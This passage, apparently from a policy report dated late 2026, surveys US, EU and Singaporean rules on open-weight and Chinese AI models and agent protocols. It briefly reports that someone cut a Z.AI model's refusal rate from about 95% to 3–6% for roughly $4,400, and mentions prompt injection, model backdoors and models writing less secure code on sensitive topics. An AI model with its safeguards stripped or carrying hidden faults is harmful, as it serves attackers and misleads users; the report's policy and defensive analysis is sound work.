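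In November, three people told Reuters that the Trump administration was considering requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. According to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, officials hoped to discourage such use without new restrictions, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support.

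Two House committee chairmen want to go further. On 20 November they recommended barring Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they also want an American open-weight initiative, which the signatories of the July letter might welcome.

| US measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | Effect on open weights |
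|---|---|---|
| Testing under the June order | Operating, voluntary | Reportedly exempt |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Covers only what signatories can control |
| DeepSeek removal order | In force for civilian agencies | Bars one developer's models |
| Rule on overseas computing | In force | May slow new Chinese models |
| Testing of open models | Under consideration in August | Would end the exemption |
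| Disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion | Would leave use legal |
| Wider federal ban | Recommended by House chairmen | Would bar Chinese models from some uses |
| FRONTIER Act | House draft | Would set minimum safety standards for powerful models |

Congress is also considering tighter limits on chip exports. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that a proposed Senate amendment to the annual defence bill would ban exports of some of the most powerful chips to China, and that the version the House passed has no comparable ban. So far, the government has acted most on Amodei's first request, and the signatories have avoided a general restriction on open models.

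### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, already sets binding rules for open models. It exempts developers of general-purpose models from some requirements if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. These developers don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or supply separate information to companies that build on the model. Those based outside the EU don't need a representative there.

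The reasoning is that publishing a model already provides much of the information in that paperwork. But people can learn little about the training data from published weights, so these developers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of what they trained on.

A model with "systemic risk" loses the exemption. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations for each parameter and each token of training data. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters on every token and trains on 20 trillion tokens, that gives

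6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁵

which is just over the line. With 40 billion parameters, the total would be 4.8 × 10²⁴, well below it. An efficiently trained model could therefore be dangerous without reaching the threshold, so the European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its capabilities.

Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by simulating attacks, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties are the same for open and closed models because publishing a model's weights doesn't make it less useful to an attacker. The Act's preamble says that early notice to the Commission is especially valuable for open models, since the rules may be harder to enforce after release.

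These rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The rules apply to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, and a company with European customers has good reason to comply. A developer with no business in Europe has much less to lose by refusing. Even full compliance would not remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

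### Standards for agents

Governments have mostly left agent protocols to industry. In February 2026, CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. It supports industry-led standards and protocols that open source communities maintain, and it funds or conducts research on agent security and identity. A month earlier, CAISI had asked the public how to protect agents from threats such as prompt injection.

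In February, NIST's cybersecurity centre also proposed a project on identifying agents and controlling what they may do. The proposal covers how companies could apply existing standards, including OAuth, and lists MCP among the relevant protocols. If a purchasing agent can spend up to $500, for example, the supplier should be able to check who gave it that authority, and the company's records should show which agent used it. MCP's login rules cover only part of this, because an agent with permission to use a tool may still lack the authority to make a particular purchase.

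Singapore released a broader governance framework for agents in January. It advises organisations to limit what agents can access, keep people accountable for the agents and decide which actions need human approval. The framework is voluntary, as are the NIST projects and the incident guidance that three US agencies published in October.

Governments could make some of this binding through their purchasing. A US agency could require a login on every MCP server it buys, unless the server offers only public information. The maintainers wouldn't have to change the protocol, and suppliers could use the same secure settings for their other customers. The requirement would be easier to enforce than a rule on downloaded weights, because the agency can refuse to pay for a server that doesn't meet it.

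Writing a protocol's details into law would be riskier. A regulation from early 2026 that required MCP's session numbers would have conflicted with the revised protocol by the end of July. A rule that required only an outcome, such as servers rejecting users they can't identify, would still have been compatible with it.

### A model that people have already copied

Some of these measures can do little after a model's release, as with GLM-5.3. Its Chinese developer, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what others can export to the company but doesn't stop Americans from using what it gives away.

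A pre-release test would come too late for GLM-5.3, though it could help with the next version. American law can't easily force a company in China to take part in testing. The US government could forbid American hosting sites and cloud companies to carry untested models, which would make them less convenient to use, but people could still download them elsewhere. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China's government would have to agree. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

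The test would also have to measure what the model can do without its safeguards. According to the House report, someone reduced the refusal rate of Z.AI's newest open model from roughly 95% to 3–6% for an estimated $4,400. Even a good test protects people only if a bad result delays the release or gives defenders time to prepare.

A ban on using Chinese models domestically would change which models law-abiding companies run. DoorDash, which signed the July letter, told the committees that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. A ban would make companies less dependent on Chinese developers and less exposed to hidden faults in Chinese models. The report cites researchers who found that some of these models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive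 topics.

But attackers would keep their copies of the models. In the foreword to the report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open source hacking tool from China with a DeepSeek model. An American ban on business use wouldn't have affected that attack. A broad ban could also hurt defenders. Without an exception for security work, it would have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM 5.2 to investigate its break-in.

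A disclosure rule would leave both attackers and defenders free to use the model. Its value depends on what companies have to disclose. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. The company says it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers and keeps its data separate, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. If Airbnb disclosed only that it uses a Chinese model, guests might think their messages go to China.

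The House chairmen's proposed "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, could be more useful for safety. If it gave each model's version, later changes and host, a company could quickly find the affected products when someone discovered a backdoor in a model. That would help just as much with American and European models, so there is little safety reason to limit the list to Chinese ones.

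Such a list would still depend on suppliers knowing and admitting what they use. Cursor's customers learned that Composer 2 came from a Moonshot model only after an independent developer identified it. An auditor could catch a renamed model by comparing its weights with published ones, but extensive retraining would make the match harder to prove.
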